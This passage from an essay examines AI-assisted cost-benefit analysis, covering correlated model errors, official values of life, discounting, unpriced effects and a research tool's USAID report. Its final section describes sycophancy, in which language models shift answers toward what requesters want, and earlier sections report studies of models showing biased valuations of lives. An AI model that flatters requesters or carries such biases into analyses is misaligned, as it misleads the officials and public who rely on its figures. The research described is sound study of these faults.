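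Models may not make this mistake, though. Their training text includes safety manuals as well as textbooks, and a model that reasons before answering may bring up the power supply unprompted. Researchers could easily test this by describing the three safeguards, mentioning in passing that they share a power supply, and counting how many models answer 0.001. They should give the same question to human analysts, who have certainly made this mistake. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments with multiple programs had assumed independence and therefore couldn't test it.

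### How many opinions five models are worth

The same reasoning applies to estimates. If five independent experts put the yearly risk of a leak near 2%, their agreement is good evidence. Agreement among five language models is weaker evidence because their training overlaps, as with the chatbots and the tariff formula.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made the same mistake more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

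The 60% is a rate of agreement, not a correlation. A correlation of errors is 0 if one model's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. Kim and colleagues measured a correlation in another task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65. This may be somewhat too high, because whenever a human rating was odd, both models in a pair appeared to be wrong in the same direction.

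A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent opinions. If *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the average of the estimates is as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. For five models with a correlation of 0.6,

$$\frac{5}{1 + 4 \times 0.6} \approx 1.5$$

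Averaging five independent estimates would cut the typical error by 55%, but averaging these five cuts it by only about 18%, because their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6. Adding more models with the same correlation hardly helps. A hundred would be equivalent to 1.66 independent estimates, and the limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, however many are added.

Newer models may be somewhat less alike. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 among 15 models, including several leading models as of mid-2026. At those values, five models provide roughly as much evidence as two independent ones. But Chen measured whether models got test questions right or wrong, and nobody knows whether their errors in estimating the risk of a leak are as strongly correlated.

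The formula also gives little information about the worst case, in which every model is wrong. Chen gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems. Of the 330 problems that every model attempted, all 67 models failed 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs failed together predicted only about 2%. With so few cases, the true rate is uncertain, and some of the 17 might be mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong. Still, the result suggests that even someone who has measured how often pairs of models fail together can underestimate how often the whole group fails.

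Models might fail on the same question because they learned the same error, or only because the question is hard. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) separates the two causes by comparing models on tasks of similar difficulty, and treats a shared failure on an easy task as stronger evidence of a link than one on a hard task. Adding a model with different training might help if the others learned the same error, but it would probably struggle with a hard question too.

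Asking one model the same question repeatedly provides even weaker evidence. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that 2,000 linked answers can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones, and that analysts who ignore this will report uncertainty ranges that are too narrow.

Reviewers from different organizations aren't necessarily independent either. Ghanem argues that standards for checking software treat a reviewer who works for a different organization as independent, although both organizations may be using the same model. In a policy dispute, if an agency and its critics each hire a consultant, and both consultants use the same model to estimate the risk of a leak, both sides may mistake the matching estimates for confirmation. A maintenance log or an engineer's inspection of the valves would be a better second check, even if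 it were less precise, because its errors would have different causes.

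## How AI analyses put a price on lives

Nobody has published the chance of a leak at the depots, but governments do publish prices for preventing a death. A language model that cites one of these prices has still made five choices, though the input may look settled: the agency, the year, the unit (whole lives or years of life), whether every life gets the same price, and the discount rate for later deaths. Human analysts make the same choices, and any one of them can reverse an analysis's conclusion.

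### Official values and their years

American transport analysts now value a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. The figure comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date. The department adjusts a 2012 value of $9.1 million for inflation and real income growth, which gave $11.8 million for 2021 and $13.7 million for 2024.

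Each figure is correct for its own year. The valve example valued a life at $10 million, which gave the rule net benefits of $9.5 million. The 2025 figure would raise them to $34.5 million, and the 2012 figure would lower them to $4.2 million. Below about $8.4 million a life, the rule's costs exceed its benefits. A language model that doesn't look up the current value could easily supply an outdated one, because it was probably trained on more text with the older values than with the newest.

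New documents can also contain old dollar values. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) that puts the median American estimate at about $7 million. The figure comes from a 2003 working paper, and the notice doesn't specify which year's dollars it is in. Elsewhere the notice equates $10 million in 2001 dollars with roughly $16 million in 2023 dollars. If the $7 million is also in dollars from around 2001, it would be worth around $11 million in 2023. An AI analysis that used the $7 million unadjusted would recommend against the valves while citing a real federal document.

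British guidance often puts a price on years of life instead of whole lives. It uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health; a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of a QALY. In *Cost Benefit Analysis*, a written answer to Parliament, the Treasury minister Lord Livermore (2025) gave the official value of a QALY as £70,000 in 2020–21 prices.

Britain has other figures too, as the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) explains. The health department uses £70,000 when it compares policies. NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service should fund, generally used £20,000 to £30,000 as of May 2025, and more for very rare diseases. Officials can also use the value of a prevented fatality, which prices small changes in the risk of death much as the American figure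 does. Someone who asks a model for "the UK value of a life" could get any of these.

### Lives or years of life

Suppose a measure costs $800 million today and prevents 100 deaths among people who have about ten years left to live. Valuing each life at $12 million gives a benefit of $1.2 billion, which is $400 million more than the cost. Valuing each year of life at $500,000 instead gives a benefit of $500 million for the same people's 1,000 life-years, which is $300 million less than the cost.

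The two prices can come from the same evidence. One way to get a value per life-year, *v*, is to spread the value of a statistical life (VSL) over the years that a typical person has left. If that is 40 years,

$$v = \frac{VSL}{\sum_{t=1}^{40} \frac{1}{(1+r)^t}}$$

With a VSL of $12 million, a year is worth $300,000 without discounting (*r* = 0) and about $519,000 at a 3% discount rate. A reader therefore can't tell from "$500,000 a life-year" that someone has already applied a discount rate. An analyst who uses 3% here should also discount each person's ten remaining years, which lowers the measure's benefit to about $443 million.

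Supporters of counting life-years argue that a policy that gives children another 70 years does more good than one that gives old people another 10. Others would count whole lives, because someone with 10 years left may want to keep them as badly as a younger person wants to keep 40. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* proposes reconciling the methods by deriving the values of a life, a life-year and a QALY from the same people's preferences about health and longer life.

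At the Treasury's £70,000 a year, ten years for each of the 100 people would be worth at most £70 million, or £700,000 a person. Part of the gap between £700,000 and $14.2 million comes from counting years instead of lives, and part from the lower British price for each year.

### Whether every life has the same price

American agencies normally use the same value for a life at any age. The Federal Register notice describes two agencies that departed from this practice. One was the Environmental Protection Agency, which in 2003 gave a lower value to the lives of people over 65 in an analysis of an air-pollution plan. The public outcry over this "senior discount" discouraged other agencies from doing the same.

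In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance telling analysts to test their results by valuing the life of anyone under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026, arguing that the evidence consisted of four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that none dealt with dangerous products. The value assigned to a child's life would also have halved at 18. Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote the research behind the proposal, had warned that the ratio of child to adult values was uncertain.

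Pricing life-years brings back the senior discount without mentioning age. At $500,000 a year, a person with ten years left is worth $5 million and a person with forty is worth $20 million. When a language model switches from lives to life-years, the switch therefore favors one side of this dispute, though the sentence that makes it may look purely technical.

Income raises a similar problem. People with more money can pay more for safety, so a price based on willingness to pay rises with income. The Transportation Department raises its figure as Americans get richer, but it doesn't set a higher price for richer Americans within the same year.

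Analysts who need a value for another country often adjust one from a country that has been studied more:

$$VSL_B = VSL_A \times \left(\frac{Y_B}{Y_A}\right)^{\eta}$$

Here *Y* is average income and η is the percentage by which the value of a statistical life rises when income rises by 1%. For a country with a tenth of American income, the American value of $14.2 million falls to $1.42 million if η is 1, and to about $450,000 if η is 1.5. Saving 100 people there is worth $142 million or about $45 million, compared with $1.42 billion at the American value.

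A poor country's government has a reason to use the low figure, because it is spending its own citizens' money and they may have more urgent needs. But a donor who used these prices to choose between countries would value an American's life ten to thirty times as much as a life in the poor country. A model can't select the appropriate calculation without information about who is paying and what they are trying to decide.

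### Deaths that lie in the future

Some measures prevent deaths only decades later, for example by banning a substance that slowly causes cancer. The table compares two versions of the $800 million measure, one that prevents the 100 deaths now and one that prevents them in 20 years.

| How the analyst values the 100 deaths | Benefit today | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million a life, averted now | $1.2 billion | +$400 million |
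| $500,000 a life-year, averted now | $500 million | −$300 million |
| $12 million a life, averted in 20 years, discounted at 2% | $808 million | +$8 million |
| The same at 3% | $664 million | −$136 million |
| The same at 7% | $310 million | −$490 million |
| $12 million a life, rising by 2% a year, averted in 20 years, discounted at 3% | $987 million | +$187 million |
| $500,000 a life-year, averted in 20 years, discounted at 7% | $129 million | −$671 million |

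If the deaths are 20 years away and each life is valued at a fixed $12 million, the measure just passes at the 2% discount rate, which the White House withdrew in 2025. It fails at 3% and 7%, the rates in the reinstated guidance.

Defenders of discounting say it reflects what else the money could be used for, not a judgment that people who die later matter less. If $808 million earns 2% a year, it grows to $1.2 billion in 20 years, which the government could then spend on saving lives. This is a good argument for discounting the money, but it doesn't establish what dollar value a life will have by then.

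If people keep getting richer, they will probably pay more for safety in 20 years than they do now, so it matters whether the value placed on health rises over time. Britain's Green Book long allowed for such a rise by discounting health at 1.5% instead of the usual 3.5%. In their 2026 review, Freeman and Groom recommended dropping the special rate. They would convert health into money at a value that rises by perhaps 2% a year, then apply the usual discount rate.

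Under the old 3.5% rate, discounting future health at 3.5% while letting its value rise by 2% a year gives nearly the same answer as discounting it at 1.5%. An analyst who applies the new 3% rate but forgets to let the value of health rise will undervalue a benefit 20 years away by about a third. A language model could make this mistake after reading a news story about the lower headline rate.

Some health economists doubt that health should be discounted like money. In the York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes argues that people can't save or trade health, and that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health in old age.

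### Two ways a model can get the price wrong

Language models need different tests for two possible faults. A model may quote the wrong official value, and its analyses may also reflect preferences acquired in training, such as a tendency to favor some groups or some kinds of spending.

Anyone can check the first by asking a model for the Transportation Department's value for a given year and comparing the answer with the department's table. The best evidence so far is indirect. Rao and colleagues found that models with search sometimes invent web addresses. A model that cites the department's real page could still pick the wrong value from the 14 listed there, such as the one for 2016.

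A correct citation also doesn't rule out the second fault. A model that favors younger people could quote $14.2 million accurately and then use life-years instead, on the grounds that they suit the problem better. A researcher could test for this by giving a model the same case several times, changing only who is at risk, and checking whether its choice of method changes. In the simpler studies below, models chose between options or divided a budget. The results show which preferences a model might bring to an analysis, but not whether it does.

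### Choosing between life stories

Economists often estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, point out that people in such jobs aren't typical, that the jobs differ from safer ones in more than risk, and that people are bad at judging small risks. The researchers instead wrote short life stories, gave people two of them, and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

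Each character's income and age at death varied randomly, along with details such as hardship at work. The choices therefore show how much income people would give up for a longer life, without anyone having to think about probabilities. The main analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered the same questions before the human results were published, so it couldn't have copied them.

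The model's choices predicted a random respondent's choices better than another respondent's did. The correlation was 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.22 between two respondents. This is partly because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair of stories four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time.

The model did less well as a source of prices. When it answered immediately, it valued a longer life, relative to income, about 45% more highly than people did, a difference that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, the difference was about 127%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Both percentages are calculated from the published coefficients. The second result is probably more relevant to policy analyses.

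When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the order of the stories also affected its choices, about five times as strongly as it affected people's and in the opposite direction. Abdel Haq and colleagues corrected for this, but someone who asks the question only once can't.

Their experiment is good evidence that models have learned a lot about what Americans want from life. It provides little evidence of how a model weighs other people's lives, because the question was always which life to choose for oneself.

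### The price of an hour

Many analyses also put a price on time, such as the time saved by a road or spent on paperwork. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, had GPT-4o rank 13 ways of making a car trip, some faster and some cheaper. Its choices implied an average value of $7.92 an hour, within the $6.02 to $10.56 range from an earlier study of people.

GPT-4o's valuations of time varied less with income than people's do. When Yan and colleagues raised the imaginary driver's wage from $15 to $50 an hour, the model's value for an hour rose only from $6.74 to $8.77.

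The prices on offer had a much larger effect. For a woman in her twenties with a degree who earned $25 an hour and was on a business trip, an hour was worth about $8 with the cheapest set of options and about $43 with the most expensive (calculated from the published regressions). People also value an hour more when the options cost more, so this isn't only a fault of the model. But neither figure is a fixed value that the model would use in every analysis.

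### Lives in different countries

In the study that attracted the most attention, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or in another. They used the choices to calculate how many lives in one group a model would trade for one life in another. They reported that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

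Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected in *Randomness, Not Representation*, also from 2025, that the design of such tests shapes the result. If a model must choose between two outcomes, even an arbitrary tendency can look like a preference. Models often rate the outcomes as equally good when the test allows that answer.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to allow for indifference by asking each question with the options in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as having no preference. This controls for the order of the options but does not answer the objection to forced choices. A model could lean slightly but consistently towards one option when forced to choose, and still rate the lives as equal when allowed to.

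Given this objection, the ten-to-one ratio is a poor estimate of how GPT-4o would value lives in a report, where it could use the same official figure for everyone. But the bias could still do harm when an analyst asks a model to rank aid projects in several countries, because that also forces the model to choose.

### Dividing a social budget

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) gave models a task closer to real policy work. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas and 72 smaller categories. Each model did this six times for each country.

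On average, the models gave pensions about 15% of the budget, while European governments spend 40% to 45% of theirs on pensions. Housing got about 8.7%, compared with about 2% in reality, and employment got twice its real share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that models reflect actual spending less than they reflect public debate, in which housing gets a lot of attention.

The problem with this comparison is that the models had to fund education, justice and the environment from the same budget, while the real shares leave almost no room for those areas. Any model that gave schools a reasonable amount would have had to cut something else. The instructions also mentioned Spain's housing crisis and Germany's housing shortages, and the models' task was to propose spending, not describe current spending.

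The list of categories may explain much of the result. Pensions had only 5 of the 72 categories, while housing and employment had 7 each. An even split among the categories would give pensions 6.9% of the money and housing and employment 9.7% each. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9% in Spain and 8.0% in Germany, so it may have done little more than divide the money roughly evenly.

The differences between the models are harder to dismiss, because all four got the same instructions. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6% on average, and its six answers all fell between 24% and 26%. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o is about $69 billion of a $390 billion budget. Someone who used only one of the models would see a consistent answer and not know that another model would give a very different one. These are older models, and newer ones may differ less.

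### Whether to price lives at all

Defenders of pricing lives argue that governments can't avoid it. The valves cost $6.25 million for each death they prevent. An official who turns them down as too expensive has decided that preventing a death isn't worth that much, whether or not the official says so.

Stating the price openly also helps a government save more lives with the same money. If one British department pays £70,000 for each QALY while another body rejects treatments that cost slightly more than £30,000 per QALY, moving £1 million from the first to the second would lose about 14 QALYs and gain about 33. A real comparison would be less simple because the two figures serve different purposes, but nobody would notice the gap if the prices weren't stated.

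Critics object that willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so the method builds existing inequality into the price unless officials override it. They also argue that what people would pay for a little more safety is different from what a company should owe them for putting them at risk. The neighbors of the gas depots, for example, never agreed to accept risk in exchange for money. The Regulatory Policy Committee notes that the quality ratings in QALYs often come from surveys or models rather than the preferences of the individuals affected, and that dignity and independence are hard to include.

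The defenders are right that every decision implies some trade-off, but that doesn't mean a single price should settle every decision. The Federal Register notice lists product-safety laws in which Congress waived the requirement for a cost-benefit analysis. Even without such a waiver, the commission argues, an agency can openly give children priority. It shouldn't raise the price of a child's life until the calculation supports the rule it wanted.

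## Effects left out because they have no price

Lives at least have official prices. Nobody publishes one for the fear of living beside a gas depot, the quiet of a marsh or the dignity of a wheelchair user who can enter a public toilet without help. An analyst who finds no figure for such an effect, whether a person or a language model, can describe it in a sentence and leave it out of the sum. If *U* is the net value of everything without a price, the full calculation is

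$$\text{net benefits} = \text{priced benefits} - \text{priced costs} + U$$

and the headline number is right only if *U* is zero. Nobody has to decide on that zero, and it doesn't appear in the list of inputs.

### Who benefits from the zero

Suppose a town beside one of the depots is considering whether to keep a marsh next to the depot instead of selling the land to builders, and whether to put face-recognition cameras on the surrounding streets. The amounts below are present values over 20 years at a 3% discount rate.

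| Measure | Priced costs | Priced benefits | Described only in words | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the marsh | $3 million in lost land sales | $1 million in flood damage avoided | Birds, quiet, a place to walk | −$2 million |
| Install the cameras | $1 million for equipment and staff | $2 million in thefts prevented | People on those streets lose some privacy | +$1 million |

The marsh proposal fails and the camera proposal passes. Opponents of the marsh can cite land prices and supporters of the cameras can cite theft statistics, while the other side in each dispute has mostly verbal arguments. Leaving out effects that have no price therefore hurts the marsh's supporters and the cameras' opponents.

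In disputes over regulation, costs are usually easier to measure than benefits. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, contrasts the price of a smokestack scrubber with the value of preventing the deaths, ecosystem damage and extinctions that a rule might avert. People who distrust regulation also complain that effects are left out. *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Failure to Learn from the Past*, written from a classical-liberal point of view, argues that the method doesn't properly account for the "unseen" consequences of policy. A business that never opens because of a rule would be one example.

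A language model that searches for inputs can find only what somebody has published, and the program it writes can add only numbers, so the total leaves out effects that have no published price, such as effects on privacy. The report may mention privacy in its text, but that remark is likely to be lost when someone quotes the total. The model could also make up a price for privacy, which would include the effect but make the total depend on a figure without a source.

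### Soft variables in trials and regulations

In a 1971 critique of probability calculations in jury trials, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe summed up the problem as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist." Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley had proposed that jurors use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. In one of their examples, a palm print like the defendant's is on the knife that killed his girlfriend, and one person in a thousand has such a print. By their method, a juror who was 25% sure of the defendant's guilt before hearing about the print should be 99.7% sure afterward.

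Tribe objected that this calculation leaves out possibilities that are hard to put a number on. A guilty man might have worn gloves or wiped the knife, and somebody might have framed an innocent one. Leaving these out gives them a probability of zero. If each has a probability of 10%, the juror should be only about 75% sure:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.25}{0.9 \times 0.25 + (0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1) \times 0.75} \approx 0.75$$

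Tribe suspected that Finkelstein and Fairley had overlooked the possibility of a frame-up because it was hard to fit into their formula. He concluded that people may make more mistakes when they quantify some of the important factors than when they quantify none. But he allowed that professional decision-makers with enough time and mathematical skill might learn not to give the numbers too much weight.

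Government agencies have professional analysts, and their analyses still have large gaps. Sinden examined 45 cost-benefit analyses that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepared for major rules between 2002 and 2015. In 80% of them, the agency lacked the data to quantify kinds of benefits it had itself described as at least potentially important, significant or substantial. Sinden also cites Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, who found that only two of 106 agency analyses fully quantified both costs and benefits.

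A 2011 rule on mercury from power plants shows how narrow the priced part can be. According to Sinden, EPA priced only one effect of mercury on health, the lower IQ of children whose mothers had eaten fish caught for recreation in American waters while pregnant. It left out fish from shops, possible heart disease and all damage to wildlife. The mercury benefits came to about $5 million a year and the costs to $9.6 billion. When the Supreme Court ruled against EPA in 2015 for ignoring costs when it decided to regulate, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it would not even be rational to impose billions in costs for a few dollars in benefits. (The rule would also have reduced fine-particle pollution, a side benefit that EPA valued at tens of billions of dollars.)

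An agency can also remove a price that an earlier analysis included. In 2017 the Trump administration wanted to repeal a rule protecting wetlands. Sinden reports that EPA issued a new analysis that listed previously quantified benefits as unquantifiable. This cut the estimated benefits by 85% to 90%, so they no longer exceeded the costs.

EPA has since done the same for fine particles and ozone, two of the most harmful air pollutants. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the agency has stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that cleaner air prevents. The change came in January with a rule on turbines. Health Policy Watch notes that the analysis for that rule does include its cost to industry, roughly $22.6 million a year.

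EPA's reason was that its old estimates gave the public false confidence. Newsday reports that under President Biden the agency had claimed up to $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent on reducing fine particles. A single figure without a range does mislead people, but the obvious remedy is to publish the range. According to The Republic, an EPA spokesperson told reporters that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effect on health. Officials may still consider that effect when they make the decision, but the health benefits are missing from the total.

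### Whether a wrong price is better than none

In *Pricing the Priceless*, Ackerman and Heinzerling (2002) argue against filling these gaps by pricing more effects. Health and nature aren't goods for sale, they argue, so any price an analyst gives them is artificial and hides the moral question of who may harm whom. They also object that a typical analysis has nearly complete figures for costs but very incomplete ones for benefits, which makes its apparent objectivity misleading. They want officials to weigh the effects without converting them into money.

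In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) takes the objection seriously but still wants officials to quantify what they can. From 2009 to 2012, he ran the White House office that reviews regulations. He separates three complaints that people often treat as one. Officials may not know the size of an effect or what people would pay for it. They may know what people would pay but think it is the wrong basis for a decision. Or they may think that dignity, for example, is too different from money for any sum to be equivalent to it.

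Sunstein's example is a rule that gives people in wheelchairs independent access to public toilets. If they would each pay $200 a year for it, the benefit could still be worth more than $200, because willingness to pay may be a poor measure of how much their lives improve. Fairness might also justify the rule even if it cost other people more than that. But Sunstein argues, as defenders of pricing lives do, that any decision on the rule implies some value for dignity, and that refusing to state this value only hides the trade-off.

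But a decision usually implies only a minimum or a maximum value. A town that keeps the marsh shows that it values the birds and the quiet at $2 million or more. It doesn't need to know whether they are worth $3 million or $30 million.

### Numbers outweigh words

Experiments suggest that readers tend to give less weight to effects described in words, rather than giving them extra weight to make up for a missing price. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants, who chose between options that were each better in one way. The researchers randomly varied which quality they gave as a number and which they gave in words or pictures. People shifted toward the option that was better on the numerical quality, a pattern the researchers call "quantification fixation".

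In one experiment, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the company and the other was more likely to stay.

| What participants saw as a number | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

The instructions explained what the words meant, for example that "likely" stood for 70%, so everyone had the same information. When both qualities were in the same format, people's choices did not differ significantly between words and numbers. Putting only one quality into numbers changed many people's choices.

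Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in a public decision. Participants chose whether a city should build the park with the larger benefit to the community or the more efficient one. When benefit appeared as a number and efficiency as a bar on a chart, 84.1% chose the park with the larger benefit. With the formats swapped, 75% did. The effect reversed when the researchers replaced scores such as 75/100 with awkward equivalents such as 51/68: 72.7% chose the park with the larger benefit when benefit was the number, and 78.4% did when efficiency was the number. This supports their explanation that people rely on numbers because numbers are usually easy to compare, since two bars on a chart are probably easier to compare than 51/68 and 23/92.

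The effect also persisted when participants' own money was at stake. It was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, but actual skill with numbers made no clear difference. This is a concern for policy analysis because people who read cost-benefit reports are probably more comfortable with numbers than most.

None of the options came from an AI-written report, and participants always saw both qualities. The experiments therefore tested how people weigh an effect described to them in words. People presumably give even less weight to an effect that the summary leaves out.

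### The USAID report

In February 2025, while the Trump administration was dismantling the US foreign-aid agency USAID, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, to assess the agency "in net cost-benefit terms". In his prompt, which Econlib reproduces, he asked for serious analyses based on evidence and for five to ten pages with full citations, and he told the tool to "look past the rhetoric on both sides of the debate".

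The report leaned toward the conclusion that USAID's benefits outweighed its costs, "though with important qualifiers by sector and context". Cowen quoted this conclusion in *Deep Research considers the costs and benefits of US AID* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and linked to several human-written sources. He agreed that the agency appeared to pass a cost-benefit test, but he thought intermediaries had captured too much of it and wanted to remove nearly all its consultants. He also wrote that he couldn't easily judge reports that the agency had spent billions to help overthrow Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad.

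David Henderson, another economist, replied on Econlib that the report was somewhat one-sided. He quoted its passage on democracy, which says American support helped avoid violence in Kenya's 2013 election. The report concedes that political aid might have raised suspicion of foreign influence and held back more organic change, but calls the evidence "scant either way". It then concludes that without USAID, some gains in freedom and rights would probably not have happened.

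Henderson thought the report had two main omissions. It didn't discuss whether USAID money had helped overthrow governments, such as Bangladesh's, though he didn't know whether that was true. It also left out some of the spending that DOGE had criticized as misuse. He thought the prompt might be part of the reason, because a tool told to look past rhetoric might skip criticism that people had made passionately.

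Daniel Kuehn, a commenter, replied that people use such a tool because it separates good claims from bad ones, so omitting a claim isn't a fault until someone shows that it was correct. An opera in Colombia, one of DOGE's best-known examples, got its grant from the State Department, not USAID. Kuehn added that "misuse" might mean only that Henderson disliked what the money was for.

Most of Henderson's examples concern disputed facts rather than effects without a price. The spending that DOGE criticized is already in dollars. The Center for Global Development, a research group, added up a similar White House list and got about $120 million over roughly two decades, or about 0.01% of the agency's budget. Even if every item were pure waste, counting them all would hardly change a verdict on the whole agency, though critics could answer that the list was only a sample. The claim about Bangladesh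 is also a question of fact first. An analyst has to put a value on toppling a government, for which no manual gives a price, only if the claim is true.

The effects that really have no price are those in the report's passage on democracy, which weighed them in words and decided in USAID's favor. The passage didn't count them as zero, so the case is a poor example of the fault Tribe described. But because the weighing was done in words, a reader can't tell how much the gains in freedom contributed to the verdict, or whether the verdict would be the same without them.

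An omission alone proves little, as Kuehn rightly says. But when the tool doesn't mention a well-known charge, readers can't tell whether it checked and rejected the charge or never came across it. Here they could have told if the tool had included one sentence saying that the State Department had paid for the opera.

### Evidence from AI-written analyses

No published study appears to have directly measured how often AI-written cost-benefit analyses leave out effects that have no price. The claim that they do is an inference from how cost-benefit analysis works and how human analysts have used it.

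The closest evidence comes from *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), in which AI models scored laws on five policy areas. One of the laws was the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large technology platforms. Six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave it between 77.5 and 100 for antitrust, its main subject. None gave it more than 4.2 for industrial policy. A model calibrated with a detailed scoring guide gave it 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy.

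The general-purpose models may have missed the law's side effects. But the calibrated model scored all five areas between 39 and 50, so it may be bad at distinguishing a law's main subject from the other areas. The models also scored the law without adding up its costs and benefits.

Telling a model to price everything might not help much. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how language models trade a user's comfort against money. The models sometimes gave up the user's comfort for a small reward, and sometimes refused offers that involved no inconvenience. Such a model's prices for privacy or quiet could be just as erratic.

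Language models may also have an advantage here because they can list dozens of possible effects in seconds, including some that a tired official would forget. A researcher could test whether those effects influence the result by giving a model two versions of the same case, one with a published price for the marsh's wildlife and one without, and comparing its conclusions.

### How large the missing effect must be

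Analysts can use break-even analysis to account for an effect that has no price, by working out how large it would have to be to change the verdict. In an example from Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a project has $60 million in benefits and $55 million in quantifiable costs, so any further costs would have to exceed $5 million to make it a bad idea.

A total like that is hard to judge, so it helps to divide it among the people affected. If *G* is the gap between priced costs and priced benefits, *N* the number of households and *r* the discount rate, the break-even value per household per year over 20 years is

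$$u^* = \frac{G}{N \times \sum_{t=1}^{20} \frac{1}{(1+r)^t}}$$

Suppose the town has 8,000 households. At 3%, the sum in the formula is about 14.9. For the marsh,

$$u^* = \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000 \times 14.9} \approx 17 \text{ dollars}$$

The marsh is worth keeping if the average household values the birds, the quiet and the walks at more than about $17 a year. By the same calculation, the cameras are a bad idea if the average household would pay more than about $8 a year to avoid them. Residents can estimate both amounts, and their answers might well reverse both verdicts.

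Sunstein suggests looking for upper or lower limits on the effect, or for similar cases that already have a price. If households near another marsh pay $30 a year to maintain it, the measure for this marsh is probably justified. If no such evidence exists, the analyst can still state the condition that would justify the measure and what information is missing.

Sunstein gives the example of a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. On most reasonable assumptions, its priced costs exceeded its priced benefits by at least $200 million. The Transportation Department approved it anyway, citing the danger to very young children, the anguish of parents who run over their own child, fairness to old and disabled people, and easier parking. At $9 million per life, which Sunstein gives as the standard value, $200 million equals about 22 deaths. An official who approves the rule is judging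 that these effects together are worth as much as preventing 22 more deaths. This is still a judgment, but expressing it in deaths gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

A break-even value is only as accurate as the estimates of the priced effects. If the marsh prevents $500,000 of flood damage instead of $1 million, the break-even value rises from $17 to $21 a household. Supporters of the marsh will describe the same gap as "$17 a household" and opponents as "$2 million", because the choice of unit affects how large it sounds.

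Putting the missing effect into numbers might also reduce quantification fixation, since people made nearly the same choices when all the information was in words as when it was all in numbers. In Chicago Booth, the researchers advise presenters who can't quantify an effect to stress how large it is, and a break-even value gives them a figure to compare the effect with.

If EPA's turbine rule costs industry $22.6 million a year and a statistical life is worth $14.2 million, the rule breaks even if it prevents about 1.6 deaths a year, not counting any illness it prevents. EPA has said it will keep quantifying emissions, so outside analysts can still estimate whether the rule prevents that many deaths.

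## How the requester's wishes move the result

David Henderson suspected that Tyler Cowen's prompt had influenced what the USAID report left out, even though Cowen had asked for balance. Many requesters are more open about the answer they want. A campaigner may ask for "the economic case against the valve rule", or an official may mention that the minister has already announced the rule. To find out how much such signals matter, researchers have given AI systems the same data many times and changed only the instructions.

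### Sycophancy and its source

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the requester seems to believe or want. The word normally implies a motive, but here it describes only a pattern in the answers. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses it the same way, because most studies can't observe intent.

The best-known source of the pattern is training on human approval. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further on people's judgments of its answers, so that it gives more of the kinds of answers people prefer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, explain that this feedback can favor answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Developers who want accurate answers can therefore end up rewarding inaccurate ones that people prefer.

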